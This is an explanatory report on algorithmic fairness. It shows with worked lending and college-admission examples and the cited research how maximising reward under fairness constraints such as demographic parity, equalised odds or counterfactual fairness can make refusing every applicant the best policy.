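# Why maximising reward under a fairness constraint can deny a benefit to everyone

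## What does it mean to maximise reward under a fairness constraint?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how decisions based on statistical predictions treat different groups of people, such as men and women or members of different races. Banks use such predictions to approve loans, colleges to admit students, and courts to decide whom to hold before trial. One common way to make these decisions fair is to set a fairness constraint, a condition that every acceptable decision rule must meet, and then choose the acceptable rule that best serves the decision-maker. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, recast several earlier proposals in this form. This method can fail because the best rule that meets the constraint is sometimes to refuse everyone.

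Suppose a lender receives applications from two groups of equal size, A and B. It earns £100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £400 on a default. Members of A repay 90% of the time and members of B 60%, and the lender cannot distinguish between members of the same group. A loan to a member of A therefore earns £50 on average, and a loan to a member of B loses £100. With no constraint, the lender approves all of A and none of B. Now a regulator orders it to approve the same share of each group. Each loan to a member of A then requires a loan to a member of B, and together they lose £50 on average. The lender does best by making no loans, which satisfies the constraint because it approves 0% of each group. This deprives members of A of their loans without helping members of B.

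### The optimisation problem

A *policy* is a rule that gives each applicant a probability of receiving the benefit, where the benefit might be a loan, a university place or sight of a job advertisement. The decision-maker's problem is

$$\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(X)\cdot u(X)\right].$$

Here $x$ is everything the decision-maker knows about an applicant, such as income, credit history and perhaps group membership, and $X$ is the same information for an applicant drawn at random. The policy grants the benefit to an applicant with information $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$. The reward $u(x)$ is what the decision-maker expects to gain or lose by granting that applicant the benefit instead of refusing. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all applicants, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of policies that satisfy the fairness constraint.

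*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) states the problem this way for a college, and adds a cap on the share of applicants the college can admit. The cap sets no minimum, so a policy that admits nobody satisfies it.

For the lender, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, give the reward a simple form. If $\rho(x)$ is the chance that an applicant repays, then

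$$u(x) = u_+\,\rho(x) + u_-\,(1-\rho(x)),$$

where $u_+$ is the profit on a repaid loan and $u_-$ the (negative) result of a default. With the figures above, an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying is worth $0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 400 = 50$ pounds. Nilforoshan and colleagues build the college's reward from the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted, plus a bonus if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group. That reward can't fall below zero. A lender's can.

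This report measures rewards relative to refusing the applicant, so a refusal counts as zero even if it has consequences. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, start with separate values for granting and refusing, then subtract the value of refusing from both, which does not change the best policy. The same subtraction works for systems that maximise accuracy instead of profit. If a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, granting a loan to someone who repays with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average, and refusing scores $1-p$. The reward for granting is the difference, $2p-1$.

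Without a constraint, the problem is easy. The average in the formula is a sum with one term for each kind of applicant, and the decision-maker can adjust each $\pi(x)$ without touching the others. So the best policy grants the benefit wherever $u(x)$ is positive and refuses wherever it is negative. For the lender this means approving anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds 80%, the point at which expected profit and expected loss cancel. Corbett-Davies and colleagues derive the same kind of rule for pretrial detention, with a single risk threshold for all defendants whatever their race. (The action in their setting is a burden, so the policy of never acting leaves everyone free. In lending it leaves everyone without a loan.)

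Under a fairness constraint, the lender can no longer decide on each applicant separately. What it does with one applicant limits what it may do with another, so an applicant worth £50 may no longer be worth approving. The constraint also takes absolute priority over reward, so the lender cannot choose a policy outside $\mathcal{C}$, however profitable it is. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, point out that constraining the policy amounts to implicitly changing the decision-maker's objective, as if every forbidden policy had a reward of minus infinity.

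### Four fairness criteria

**Demographic parity** holds when the same share of each group receives the benefit. If the lender approves 30% of the men who apply, it must approve 30% of the women. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) pairs this with a conditional version, under which men and women with the same credit score have the same chance of approval. The overall shares approved may still differ if men's and women's scores differ.

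Demographic parity does not depend on who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two criticisms of it from earlier work. A lender could satisfy the criterion by choosing carefully among the men and carelessly among the women, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. And if repayment rates differ between groups, even a lender with perfect foresight could not satisfy the criterion by approving exactly those who will repay. Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives.

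**Equality of opportunity** holds when the same share of each group's qualified members receives the benefit. In lending, applicants are qualified if they would repay. Suppose 80 applicants from group A and 40 from group B would repay. If the lender approves 60 of the 80, it must approve 30 of the 40. The constraint doesn't restrict how the lender treats applicants who would default.

**Equalised odds** closes that loophole by requiring that, among equally qualified people, the chance of the benefit not depend on group. If the lender approves 75% of A's future repayers and 10% of A's future defaulters, it must approve 75% and 10% in B as well. Both criteria permit the policy of perfect foresight. In practice, nobody knows at the time of the decision who would repay, and the lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so checking either criterion requires estimating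 how many of them would have.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced **counterfactual fairness**, which holds when an applicant's chance of the benefit would be the same had their group membership been different. In an example from *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025), a man has a 60% chance of getting a loan. Counterfactual fairness requires that his chance would still be 60% had he been a woman. Changing only the gender on his form is not enough to check this, because gender influences job opportunities and his income would probably be different too.

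To compute the comparison, Kusner and colleagues infer the applicant's unobserved background traits from the data, change the applicant's group in a causal model, and recalculate everything that depends on group. Their car insurance example shows why a decision can be unfair even when group is left off the form. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone would charge members of that race more, even though they are no riskier. The criterion depends heavily on the causal model, and Nilforoshan and colleagues note that it is hard to say what "changing an individual's race" means.

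### Equality without a minimum

All four criteria require two chances or shares to be equal, but none sets how large they must be. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) points out that a system satisfies demographic parity if it gives positive decisions to the same proportion of each group, whether that is everyone, nobody or any proportion in between. Similarly, a system satisfies equality of opportunity if it gives positive decisions to the same proportion of qualified applicants in each group, whatever that proportion is.

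A *constant policy* gives every applicant the same chance of the benefit, whatever the decision-maker knows about them. It therefore satisfies all four criteria. If everyone has a 20% chance, so do the members of each group, the qualified members of each group, and each applicant's counterfactual double. The *deny-all policy* is the constant policy that sets this chance to zero. Its reward is zero, so a decision-maker who maximises reward will choose it when every other permitted policy has negative reward.

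Some fairness criteria do rule out rejecting everyone. Nilforoshan and colleagues discuss *counterfactual predictive parity*, which in their college example holds when the rejected applicants of each race would have graduated at the same rate if admitted. If the college rejects everyone, the rejected applicants are all the applicants, so the policy violates this criterion whenever the groups would have graduated at different rates. Total refusal therefore satisfies the four criteria above but not every equality condition.

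The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry distinguishes complaints about being treated worse than others from complaints about being treated worse than one should be. It reports that some scholars count only the first kind, comparative complaints, as being about fairness. A reliable borrower whom the lender turns away along with everyone else has no comparative complaint, so on this view the refusal is not unfair to her, though she may still have good reason to think that she should have got the loan.

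### Whose interests count

So far, "best policy" has meant best for the decision-maker. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives separate utilities to the decision-maker, the people subject to the decision (averaged by group), and a regulator or "social planner" who judges how well-being is spread across the groups.

The interests of lenders and applicants can conflict even when nobody behaves badly. Liu and colleagues model how a loan affects the borrower's credit score, which rises on repayment and falls on default. A bank loses the money it lent on a default but earns only interest on a repayment, so a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be worthwhile for the bank than for the borrower. If, in the opening case, repaying raises a credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 50, a loan raises scores by an average of 40 points for members of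 A and 10 for members of B, although the lender loses an average of £100 on each loan to B.

| Policy | Lender's profit per pair of applicants, one from each group | Average change for A | Average change for B | Gap between groups | Demographic parity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to A only | +£50 | +40 | 0 | 40 | No |
| Lend to everyone | −£50 | +40 | +10 | 30 | Yes |
| Give everyone a 50% chance | −£25 | +20 | +5 | 15 | Yes |
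| Deny-all | £0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Both groups do best when the lender approves everyone, but under demographic parity the lender does best by approving nobody. Which policy a regulator prefers depends on what the regulator values. Gupta and colleagues consider an egalitarian planner, who penalises the gap between groups and would rank deny-all first in this table. They also consider a planner who, following the philosopher John Rawls, judges a policy by how the worst-off group fares and would rank lending to everyone first. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) includes a planner who wants every group to reach some minimum level. If the minimum is 5 points, the lottery and lending to everyone both meet it, and deny-all does not.

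### Levelling down and Pareto dominance

*Levelling down* means reducing a gap between groups by making at least one group worse off and none better off. Unless another baseline is given, groups are compared with how they would fare under the policy the decision-maker would choose without the constraint. Denying the benefit to everyone is the extreme case, and most levelling down is much less severe.

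Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Approving 50% of each would be redistribution rather than levelling down, because A loses but B gains. Approving 40% of each would be partial levelling down, because A loses and B's approval rate stays the same, though many people still get loans. Approving 0% of each would be total denial. The gap between the groups is zero in all three cases, so a fairness report containing only the gap would be the same for each.

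Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a partial case in medicine, using an imaginary system that screens patients for future lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers first lower the threshold for flagging Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. They stop when the false alarms become unacceptable, and some gap remains. They can close it by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low risk, but this makes the system miss more cancers among white patients and helps no Black patient. (Mittelstadt and colleagues apply the term "levelling down" a little more broadly, to the whole adjustment, when the loss to one group was not needed for the gain to the other.) Moral philosophers have long disputed whether equality achieved in this way has any value. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) made levelling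 down an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself.

A policy is *Pareto-dominated* when another available policy is at least as good for every party considered and better for at least one. Whether deny-all is dominated therefore depends on which policies are available. Lending to A only would dominate it, because that policy is better for the lender and for A and no worse for B. But demographic parity rules out lending to A only, and the lender would lose money under every remaining alternative to deny-all, so none of them dominates it.

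Papers also differ in what they count as "every party considered". Nilforoshan and colleagues compare policies by the preferences of decision-makers who all value graduation but differ in how much they value diversity. Gupta and colleagues, like Wilms and Heitz, plot the decision-maker's utility against a fairness score and look for policies where improving one would worsen the other. If that score is the gap between groups, applicants' gains and losses affect the comparison only through the difference between groups. Deny-all is then Pareto-optimal in the lending example. It even dominates lending to everyone, the policy both groups of applicants like best, because it has a higher profit and a smaller gap.

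## Why can equal treatment of groups make refusing everyone the best policy?

As the previous section showed, the deny-all policy satisfies demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalised odds, and it earns zero reward. It is therefore optimal under any one of these constraints exactly when no policy satisfying that constraint earns more than zero.

Without a constraint, refusing everyone is the best policy only if no applicant is worth approving. Under a constraint, it can be best even when many applicants are worth approving, because the lender may have to accept loss-making applicants along with the profitable ones. This requires that some applicants be loss-making. In the college example of Nilforoshan and colleagues, no student has a negative reward, and the best permitted policy filled all the available places in every case they computed, even when the constraint forced the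 college to admit students by lottery.

The first step of the argument fails for some criteria that compare people who received the same decision. *Predictive parity* holds when the same share of approved borrowers repay in each group. If the lender approves nobody, there are no shares to compare, so Baumann and colleagues assume at least one approval per group. Even then, if the repayment rate that the groups must share is too low to be profitable, the lender does best by approving one person from each group and refusing everyone else. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that rejecting everyone can also violate counterfactual predictive parity, so a college with no places to offer might have no permitted policy.

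### A lender with two groups

The opening example treated everyone in a group as identical. A slightly richer example shows what the result depends on. The profit and loss on a loan are the same as before, but counted in units of £100, so that a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4. A loan to someone who repays with probability $p$ is then worth

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4,$$

which is positive when $p$ exceeds 0.8. Group A has 100 applicants. Forty of them are strong, with a 90% chance of repaying, and sixty are weak, with a 50% chance. Group B also has 100 applicants, who all look alike to the lender and each have a 60% chance. A loan is worth 0.5 to the lender if it goes to a strong applicant in A, −1.5 if it goes to a weak one, and −1 if it goes to anyone in B. With no constraint, the lender makes 40 loans, all in A, and earns 20.

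Now suppose the lender must approve the same share β of each group. As long as β is at most 0.4, it can lend only to strong applicants in A. It makes 100β loans in each group and earns

$$50\beta - 100\beta = -50\beta.$$

Any lending under the constraint loses money, so the lender's best choice is β = 0. If β rose above 0.4, the lender would run out of strong applicants in A and start losing money in both groups. At β = 0, forty people in A lose their loans, the lender loses its profit of 20, and people in B still get no loans.

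Equality of opportunity gives the same result. On average, 66 applicants in A would repay (36 of the strong and 30 of the weak), as would 60 in B. If the lender approves all 40 strong applicants in A, it reaches 36 of A's 66 repayers, or about 55%. It must then reach 55% of B's repayers. Since it can't tell which applicants in B would repay, it has to lend to 55% of everyone in B. Those loans lose about 55, while the loans in A earn only 20. Lending to half as many people in both groups halves the loss, and lending to nobody removes it. Adding weak applicants from A increases the loss, because those loans lose money and require the lender to make more loans in B.

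Deny-all is optimal under both equality of opportunity and equalised odds. It satisfies both constraints and earns zero, and no policy that satisfies equality of opportunity earns more than zero here. Every policy that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies equality of opportunity, so the same limit applies to it.

### When the lender starts lending again

Suppose that B's applicants have a 75% chance of repaying instead of 60%. A loan to B still loses money, but only 0.25 on average. Under demographic parity the lender now earns 50β − 25β = 25β, so it raises β until it runs out of strong applicants in A. It makes 40 loans in each group and earns 10. A keeps the 40 loans it would get without the constraint and B gains 40, whereas at a 60% chance of repaying the constraint left both groups with none.

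The best policy switches when B's repayment rate is 70%. At that rate, a loan to B loses 0.5, exactly what a loan to a strong applicant in A earns, so the lender is indifferent between refusing everyone and approving any equal share of each group up to 40%. A small change in B's repayment rate, or in the lender's estimate of it, can therefore determine whether 80 people get loans or nobody does.

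Under equality of opportunity, the switch from refusing everyone to lending comes at a higher repayment rate, about 73%. Each loan to a strong applicant in A requires about 1.36 loans in B, compared with one under demographic parity. If B's applicants have a 71% chance of repaying, demographic parity leads to 40 loans in each group and equality of opportunity leads to none. At 75%, equality of opportunity gives B more loans than demographic parity does, about 55. Equality of opportunity is therefore not always the safer choice, even though it takes account of who would repay.

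The condition for denial under demographic parity has a simple general form. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the sizes of the two groups, and let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the rewards from the most profitable kind of applicant in each. Deny-all is optimal exactly when

$$n_A m_A + n_B m_B \le 0.$$

Suppose the lender approves the same share β of each group. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the group sizes, and let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the most the lender can earn per loan in each group. Its total is then at most $\beta(n_A m_A + n_B m_B)$. If the sum in brackets is zero or negative, no permitted policy earns more than refusing everyone, which earns zero. If the sum is positive, the lender can make a profit by choosing β small enough to approve only the most profitable applicants in each group. In the original example, the sum is 100 × 0.5 − 100 × 1 = −50, so refusing everyone is best. The same argument works for equality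 of opportunity if we replace group size with the number of future repayers, and reward per loan with reward per expected repayment.

This condition depends only on the best applicants in each group, not on group averages or the number of strong applicants in A. A small change in B can therefore end total denial. Suppose five of B's applicants turn out to have a 90% chance of repaying, while the other 95 stay at 60%. The lender will now approve five people in each group, because all ten loans are profitable, but no more, because every further pair of loans would lose money. In A, 35 of the 40 strong applicants still lose their loans, and an auditor who looked only for a lender that refuses everyone would miss this.

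Neither demographic parity nor equality of opportunity can therefore make total denial optimal if every group contains some applicants whom the lender can identify as profitable, because the lender can always approve a few of the best from each group. Some theoretical work assumes that such applicants exist. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that maximise accuracy, for which a person is worth approving if their chance of a positive outcome is above one half. It assumes that each group contains people at or above that mark and that chances vary continuously within each group, which together exclude total denial.

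Equalised odds is more dangerous. Suppose everyone in B has an 85% chance of repaying. Without a constraint, the lender approves all of B and the 40 strong applicants in A, making 140 loans and earning 45. B's applicants all look alike, so B's repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan. Equalised odds then requires A's repayers and defaulters to have that same chance, which the lender can achieve only by treating strong and weak applicants in A alike. Every applicant in both groups must therefore have the same chance of a loan. Any chance above zero loses money on average, because lending to all of A would lose 70 and lending to all of B would earn only 25. The lender therefore refuses everyone, including the 140 people it would otherwise have approved.

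### The size of the groups

Under demographic parity, the larger group B is, the more loss-making loans the lender must make there for each profitable loan in A. Suppose A still has 40 strong and 60 weak applicants, and B's applicants still look alike. The table shows how likely B's applicants must be to repay before the lender will lend to anyone.

| Applicants in B | Loans in B for every 100 in A | Chance of repaying at which lending starts |
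|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 40% |
| 50 | 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 100 | 70% |
| 200 | 200 | 75% |
| 400 | 400 | 77.5% |

With 25 applicants in B, each with the original 60% chance, the lender approves 40 people in A and 10 in B. It earns 20 on A and loses 10 on B, for a net gain of 10. With 100 applicants in B, it refuses everyone, even though each applicant is as creditworthy as before.

So a parity rule is more likely to produce lending when the group it is meant to help is small. The lender can cover losses on group B with profits from group A, but those profits are small when most applicants come from B. As B grows, the chance of repayment its members need to get loans approaches 80%, the level at which they would get loans without the rule. Two lenders in different cities could therefore respond to the same rule in opposite ways, even if they had the same costs and judged every applicant identically.

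### The constraint as a tax and a bonus

Another proof that denial is optimal is also useful in problems with many kinds of applicant. In this proof, the lender pays an imaginary tax λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, on each loan to A and receives a bonus of λ on each loan to B. The two groups are equally large, so under demographic parity the lender makes the same number of loans to each. The taxes and bonuses therefore cancel, leaving the profit of every permitted policy unchanged.

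Now set λ to 0.75.

| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Reward | Reward after tax or bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in A | 90% | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 60 in A | 50% | −1.5 | −2.25 |
| 100 in B | 60% | −1 | −0.25 |

Every adjusted reward is negative, so any lending loses money under the scheme. The scheme doesn't change the profit of permitted policies, so any permitted policy that lends also loses money without it. Denying everyone is therefore the best permitted policy. The proof works for any λ from 0.5 to 1, because every adjusted reward is then zero or negative. A tax below 0.5 leaves the strong applicants in A profitable, and a bonus above 1 makes B's applicants profitable.

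Whenever denying everyone is optimal, a suitable λ exists. This follows from the theory of linear programs, because the lender's profit and the parity constraint are both linear in the approval probabilities. If B's applicants have a 75% chance of repaying, no such λ exists, so denying everyone is not optimal. The tax would have to be at least 0.5 to remove the profit on A's strong applicants, but any bonus above 0.25 makes B's applicants profitable. The best policy in this case corresponds to a λ of 0.25. A's strong applicants are then worth 0.25 each, so the lender approves all 40, and B's applicants are worth exactly zero, so the lender is willing to approve the 40 that parity requires.

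If the groups differ in size, the tax and the bonus must differ too. With 100 applicants in A and 25 in B, the lender makes four loans in A for each loan in B, so the bonus must be four times the tax for the two to cancel. Under equality of opportunity, the tax and bonus apply to repaid loans. In the original example, a tax of 1 on each repaid loan in A and a bonus of 1.1 on each repaid loan in B cancel because A has 66 future repayers and B has 60. These amounts also make every applicant unprofitable. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that counterfactual fairness and a causal version of equalised odds are linear constraints too, so the same kind of proof can be used for them, though it may need many multipliers.

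Taxing one group and giving the other a bonus is equivalent to setting a different approval threshold for each. A tax of 0.75 raises the threshold for A from 80% to 95%, and a bonus of 0.75 lowers the threshold for B to 65%. The best applicants in A have a 90% chance and those in B have a 60% chance, so nobody reaches their group's threshold.

Sharma and colleagues give the corresponding thresholds for a system that maximises accuracy. Under demographic parity, group $a$ has the threshold

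$$\frac{1}{2} \pm \frac{\lambda}{2\pi_a},$$

where $\pi_a$ is the group's share of the population. The sign is plus for the group that pays the tax and minus for the one that receives the bonus. If the taxed group makes up 80% of the population and λ is 0.1, its threshold rises from 50% to about 56%, while the other group's falls to 25%. The smaller group's threshold moves four times as far. Sharma and colleagues also show that λ never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population, since the thresholds would by then have reached 100% for one group and 0% for the other. That gives a computer a limited range to search.

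A better algorithm would not help the applicants. Wilms and Heitz prove that the best attainable combinations of utility and fairness depend on the population, the utilities and the fairness measure, not on whether the designer adjusts the training data, the training procedure or the finished scores. If deny-all is the lender's best permitted policy, a more effective optimisation method will find it more reliably, while a poor one might stop at a policy under which the lender still makes loans.

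Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, interpret the adjustment as a measure of social welfare. They prove that maximising profit under demographic parity is equivalent to maximising a weighted combination of profit and "welfare". The welfare scores are never negative in the disadvantaged group and never positive in the advantaged group. The weight on welfare rises as the regulator allows a smaller gap between the groups.

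The constraint produces these scores without any measurement of how loans affect the people who get them. In the lending example, it in effect treats each loan to a reliable borrower in A as a social harm of 0.75. Few regulators would defend that valuation if asked directly. They probably want more loans for B, but the constraint gives the lender equal credit for making fewer loans to A.

The tax and bonus are also imaginary, so the lender receives no money for lending to B. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022) describes a market with real payments, where a designer adds taxes and subsidies to the prices buyers face, in amounts determined by the multipliers. To meet a quota, the designer needs only a single subsidy, paid to every buyer in the target group on every item the quota covers. The underlying prices then adjust to the subsidy, an effect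 the lending example leaves out.

### If the lender could see who would repay

The lender in the example refuses everyone partly because it can't tell which of B's applicants would repay. Sixty of them would, and each of those loans would earn 1. *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) analyses an institution that can see whether each applicant is qualified. The institution gains $u(1)$ by selecting a qualified person and $u(0)$, which is zero or negative, by selecting an unqualified one. These values are the same in both groups. The advantaged group is the one with the larger share of qualified people, and $g$ is that group's share of the population.

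Under demographic parity, the institution's best policy depends on the sign of

$$g\,u(1) + (1-g)\,u(0).$$

If the sum is negative, the institution selects every qualified member of the disadvantaged group and turns away enough qualified members of the advantaged group to equalise the rates. Mouzannar and colleagues call this under-acceptance. If the sum is positive, it selects every qualified member of both groups and adds unqualified members of the disadvantaged group until the rates match. They call this over-acceptance.

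The reasoning is similar to that for the lender. Suppose the institution has selected all the qualified members of the disadvantaged group and an equal share of the advantaged group. To raise the common rate, it must add qualified people from the advantaged group and unqualified people from the disadvantaged group. The sum is the value of each further increase. Because this value stays the same, the institution either stops there or continues until it has selected every qualified person.

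In the lending example, $u(1)$ is 1 and $u(0)$ is −4. With groups of equal size the sum is −1.5, so a lender that knew who would repay would choose under-acceptance. It would make 60 loans in each group and turn away 6 of A's 66 future repayers, reducing its profit from 126 to 120. If A made up 90% of applicants, the sum would be 0.5, and the lender would instead approve all of A's future repayers and 66% of B's applicants, including 15% of B's future defaulters. The lender would switch between the two policies when A made up 80% of applicants.

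When the sum is negative, a lender with perfect information lowers the advantaged group's selection rate to the other group's qualified share, so it denies everyone only if the disadvantaged group has no qualified members. With perfect information, six people in A lose their loans. With the information in the original example, forty do, and the sixty reliable borrowers in B also go without loans, although the borrowers, costs and constraint are the same. Real lenders fall somewhere between these extremes, and the result of Mouzannar and colleagues is a poor guide for a lender that can't tell the members of one group apart.

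### Repeated decisions

So far the lender has made only one round of decisions, but in practice its decisions affect later applicants. Mouzannar and colleagues model this by making the share of each group that is qualified in the next round depend on how many of its qualified and unqualified members the institution selects in this one. The institution ignores this effect and maximises its reward one round at a time.

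Suppose that without the constraint, the institution's decisions would keep the groups permanently unequal, and that qualified people are at least as likely to stay qualified as unqualified people are to become qualified. Under-acceptance in every round then eventually equalises the two groups' qualified shares from almost any starting point. But the institution's long-run reward is no higher than without the constraint, and it may be lower because fewer people end up qualified. Over-acceptance doesn't guarantee equality, but if it does equalise the groups, the long-run reward is at least as high as without the constraint. Levelling down can therefore affect qualifications as well as decisions, with the groups becoming equal partly because fewer people in the better-off group are qualified. This depends on assumptions about how people respond to selection, which the paper does not test on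 data.

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, study a bank that looks ahead, maximising its total reward over time with later rounds counting for less. Each applicant has a *state*, which in their loan example records the bank's current beliefs about the person's chance of repaying. A repaid loan improves the state and a default worsens it. A refusal can also worsen it, because the applicant may turn to more expensive loans and become less able to repay. Applicants have their own rewards, which in this example are 1 for a loan offer and 0 for a refusal. Demographic parity requires the two groups to have the same average total of these rewards, again with later rounds counting for less.

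A bank can always satisfy this constraint by ignoring the applicants' states. If it gives everyone a 30% chance of a loan in every round, both groups receive the same number of offers on average, however their states change. Wen and colleagues prove that this works whenever the applicants' own rewards depend only on the decision, not on their state. Refusing everyone is one such policy, and it earns nothing, so the bank still refuses everyone if no permitted policy earns more than zero in total over time.

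If the applicants' rewards do depend on their states, refusing everyone may not satisfy parity. Wen and colleagues construct a case where members of the majority move automatically into a state worth 1 per round, while members of the minority stay in states worth 0. The decision-maker can't affect either group's total, so no policy can equalise them. Refusing everyone could also fail if a regulator measured borrowers' wealth instead of the number of loans, because it would equalise the loans but leave any existing gap in wealth.

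Lending that would lose money in a single round can also become worthwhile if the lender plans ahead. In the original example, suppose that 60 of B's applicants always repay, 40 never do, and the same 200 people apply twice. In the first round, the lender approves 40% of each group, choosing the strong applicants in A and a random selection from B. It loses 20 on average but learns which of its borrowers in B are reliable, about 24 of them. In the second round, it lends to those 24 and to 24 strong applicants in A, which satisfies parity and earns 36, leaving a profit of 16 over the two rounds. A lender that considers only the current round refuses everyone, so it never learns which of B's applicants are reliable.

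Wen and colleagues ran a simulation with credit-score data, though they chose several parameters by intuition. A policy that ignored race and had no fairness constraint earned the bank 10.43 but left a gap of 0.42 between the groups. Their method, which allowed a gap of up to 0.1, earned 10.40. The best policy that ignored the applicants' states left no gap and earned 10.00.

Parity cost this bank little profit because Wen and colleagues set the interest rate high enough for it to profit on the average applicant. It could lend without looking at anyone's state and still make money, so it had no reason to refuse everyone. If the average loan had lost money, the best policy that ignored applicants' states would have been to make no loans.

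## Why do some fairness criteria rule out any policy that looks at the applicant?

In most of the lending examples, the constraint still let the lender treat applicants differently, but the lender refused everyone because the profits from good loans could not cover the losses from bad ones. Total denial can also happen when a constraint permits only constant policies, which treat every applicant the same, as equalised odds did when the lender could not tell B's applicants apart.

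If every applicant has the same chance $p$ of the benefit, the decision-maker's reward per applicant is

$$\mathbb{E}[p\cdot u(X)] = p\cdot\mathbb{E}[u(X)].$$

The decision now depends only on the average reward. The decision-maker grants the benefit to as many people as it can if the average is positive, and refuses everyone if it is negative. Under demographic parity, a few clearly profitable applicants in each group are enough for some lending to continue. Here they matter only if they raise the average above zero. That condition is hard for a selective institution to meet, since it may turn most people away because it would lose by accepting them.

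### A college with uneven grades

Jørgensen and colleagues construct a case in which ability follows the same bell curve in two groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The college sees only an applicant's group and grade, and the grade is ability plus a random error. The error has variance 1 in group A and 2 in group B, so B's grades are less reliable. Group A makes up 99% of applicants, though the argument works for any split. The reward for admitting someone is their ability minus 1, which is positive for 16% of each group.

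A high grade reflects some ability and some luck, so the college's best estimate of ability is lower than the grade suggests. In A, ability and error vary equally, and half of the grade counts. In B, the error varies twice as much as ability, and only a third counts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ability}\mid g, A] = \frac{g}{1+1} = \frac{g}{2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{ability}\mid g, B] = \frac{g}{1+2} = \frac{g}{3}.$$

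With no constraint, the college admits anyone whose estimated ability is at least 1, which means a grade of at least 2 in A or 3 in B. In A, 7.9% of applicants reach the cut-off, and in B, 4.2% do. Out of 10,000 applicants, the college admits about 779 from A and 4 from B, for a total reward of about 250.

This looks unfair, since the groups are equally able. An applicant with ability 2 has a 50% chance of admission in A and a 24% chance in B. Jørgensen and colleagues agree that it seems unfair, but they doubt that the college could choose a better policy with the data it has.

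Under demographic parity, this college would still admit students, because both groups contain applicants worth admitting on the basis of their grades. It would admit 7.8% of each group, mainly by lowering B's cut-off to about 2.45, and its total reward would barely change. Jørgensen and colleagues still object that parity forces a college to admit people from B whose estimated ability is too low, or to reject people from A whose estimated ability is high enough.

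### What counterfactual fairness does to the college

A policy based on ability would be counterfactually fair, because changing an applicant's group in this model does not change their ability. But the college sees only grades, which do change. The model uses independent errors for the two groups, so an applicant with grade $g$ in A would have had a grade in B that averages $g/2$ and varies widely, with a variance of 2.5.

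The unconstrained policy is certain to admit an applicant in A with a grade of 2.1, but if she had been in B, she would have reached the cut-off of 3 only 11% of the time. Moving the cut-offs does not solve the problem. If the college is certain to admit her in A, it must also be certain to admit her in B. She could have any grade in B, so the college would have to admit everyone in B regardless of grade, and then, by the same reasoning, everyone in A.

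Giving people intermediate chances does not help either. Under counterfactual fairness, the chance of an applicant in A equals the average chance of her possible counterparts in B, and each counterpart's chance equals the average chance of their own possible counterparts in A. Her chance must therefore equal the average chance over the grades she might have after a round trip from A to B and back. The move to B halves her expected grade and the move back divides it by three, so each round trip divides it by six. An applicant who starts with a grade of 4 has an expected grade of 0.67 after one round trip and 0.11 after two. After many, her possible grades are distributed as they are in group A as a whole, wherever she started. Since her chance must equal the average after any number of round trips, every applicant in both groups must have A's average chance.

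Jørgensen and colleagues reach this conclusion through a theorem about continuous data by Nilforoshan and colleagues. One of the theorem's conditions is that a result rare in a group is unlikely for every applicant's counterfactual version. Bell-curve grades don't meet this condition, because someone with an extraordinarily high grade in one group would probably have had a very high grade in the other. The round-trip argument doesn't rely on the condition, so the conclusion still holds.

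The college can now choose only what share of applicants to admit at random. Applicants' average ability is 0 and the average reward for admitting one is −1, so admitting a share $p$ earns $-p$ per applicant. The college does best by admitting nobody, which reduces the admission rate from 7.9% in group A and 4.2% in group B to zero in both. Jørgensen and colleagues remark that this might encourage the college to collect better data, but they don't consider admitting nobody a serious answer to the question of whom to admit.

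### Equalised odds and deliberately worse data

In this example, equalised odds means that applicants of equal ability must have the same chance of admission in both groups. Jørgensen and colleagues show that no pair of grade cut-offs achieves this unless the college admits everyone or nobody.

Suppose the college uses a cut-off of 2 for both groups. An applicant with ability 3 is rejected only through bad luck. Large errors are more common in B, so she gets in 84% of the time in A and 76% in B. An applicant with ability 1 needs a large error in her favour, so she gets in 16% of the time in A and 24% in B. Lowering B's cut-off would narrow the gap at ability 3 but widen it at ability 1, and raising it would do the reverse. A college that must use cut-offs can therefore satisfy the criterion only by admitting everyone or nobody. It admits nobody, because admitting everyone would give an average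 reward of −1.

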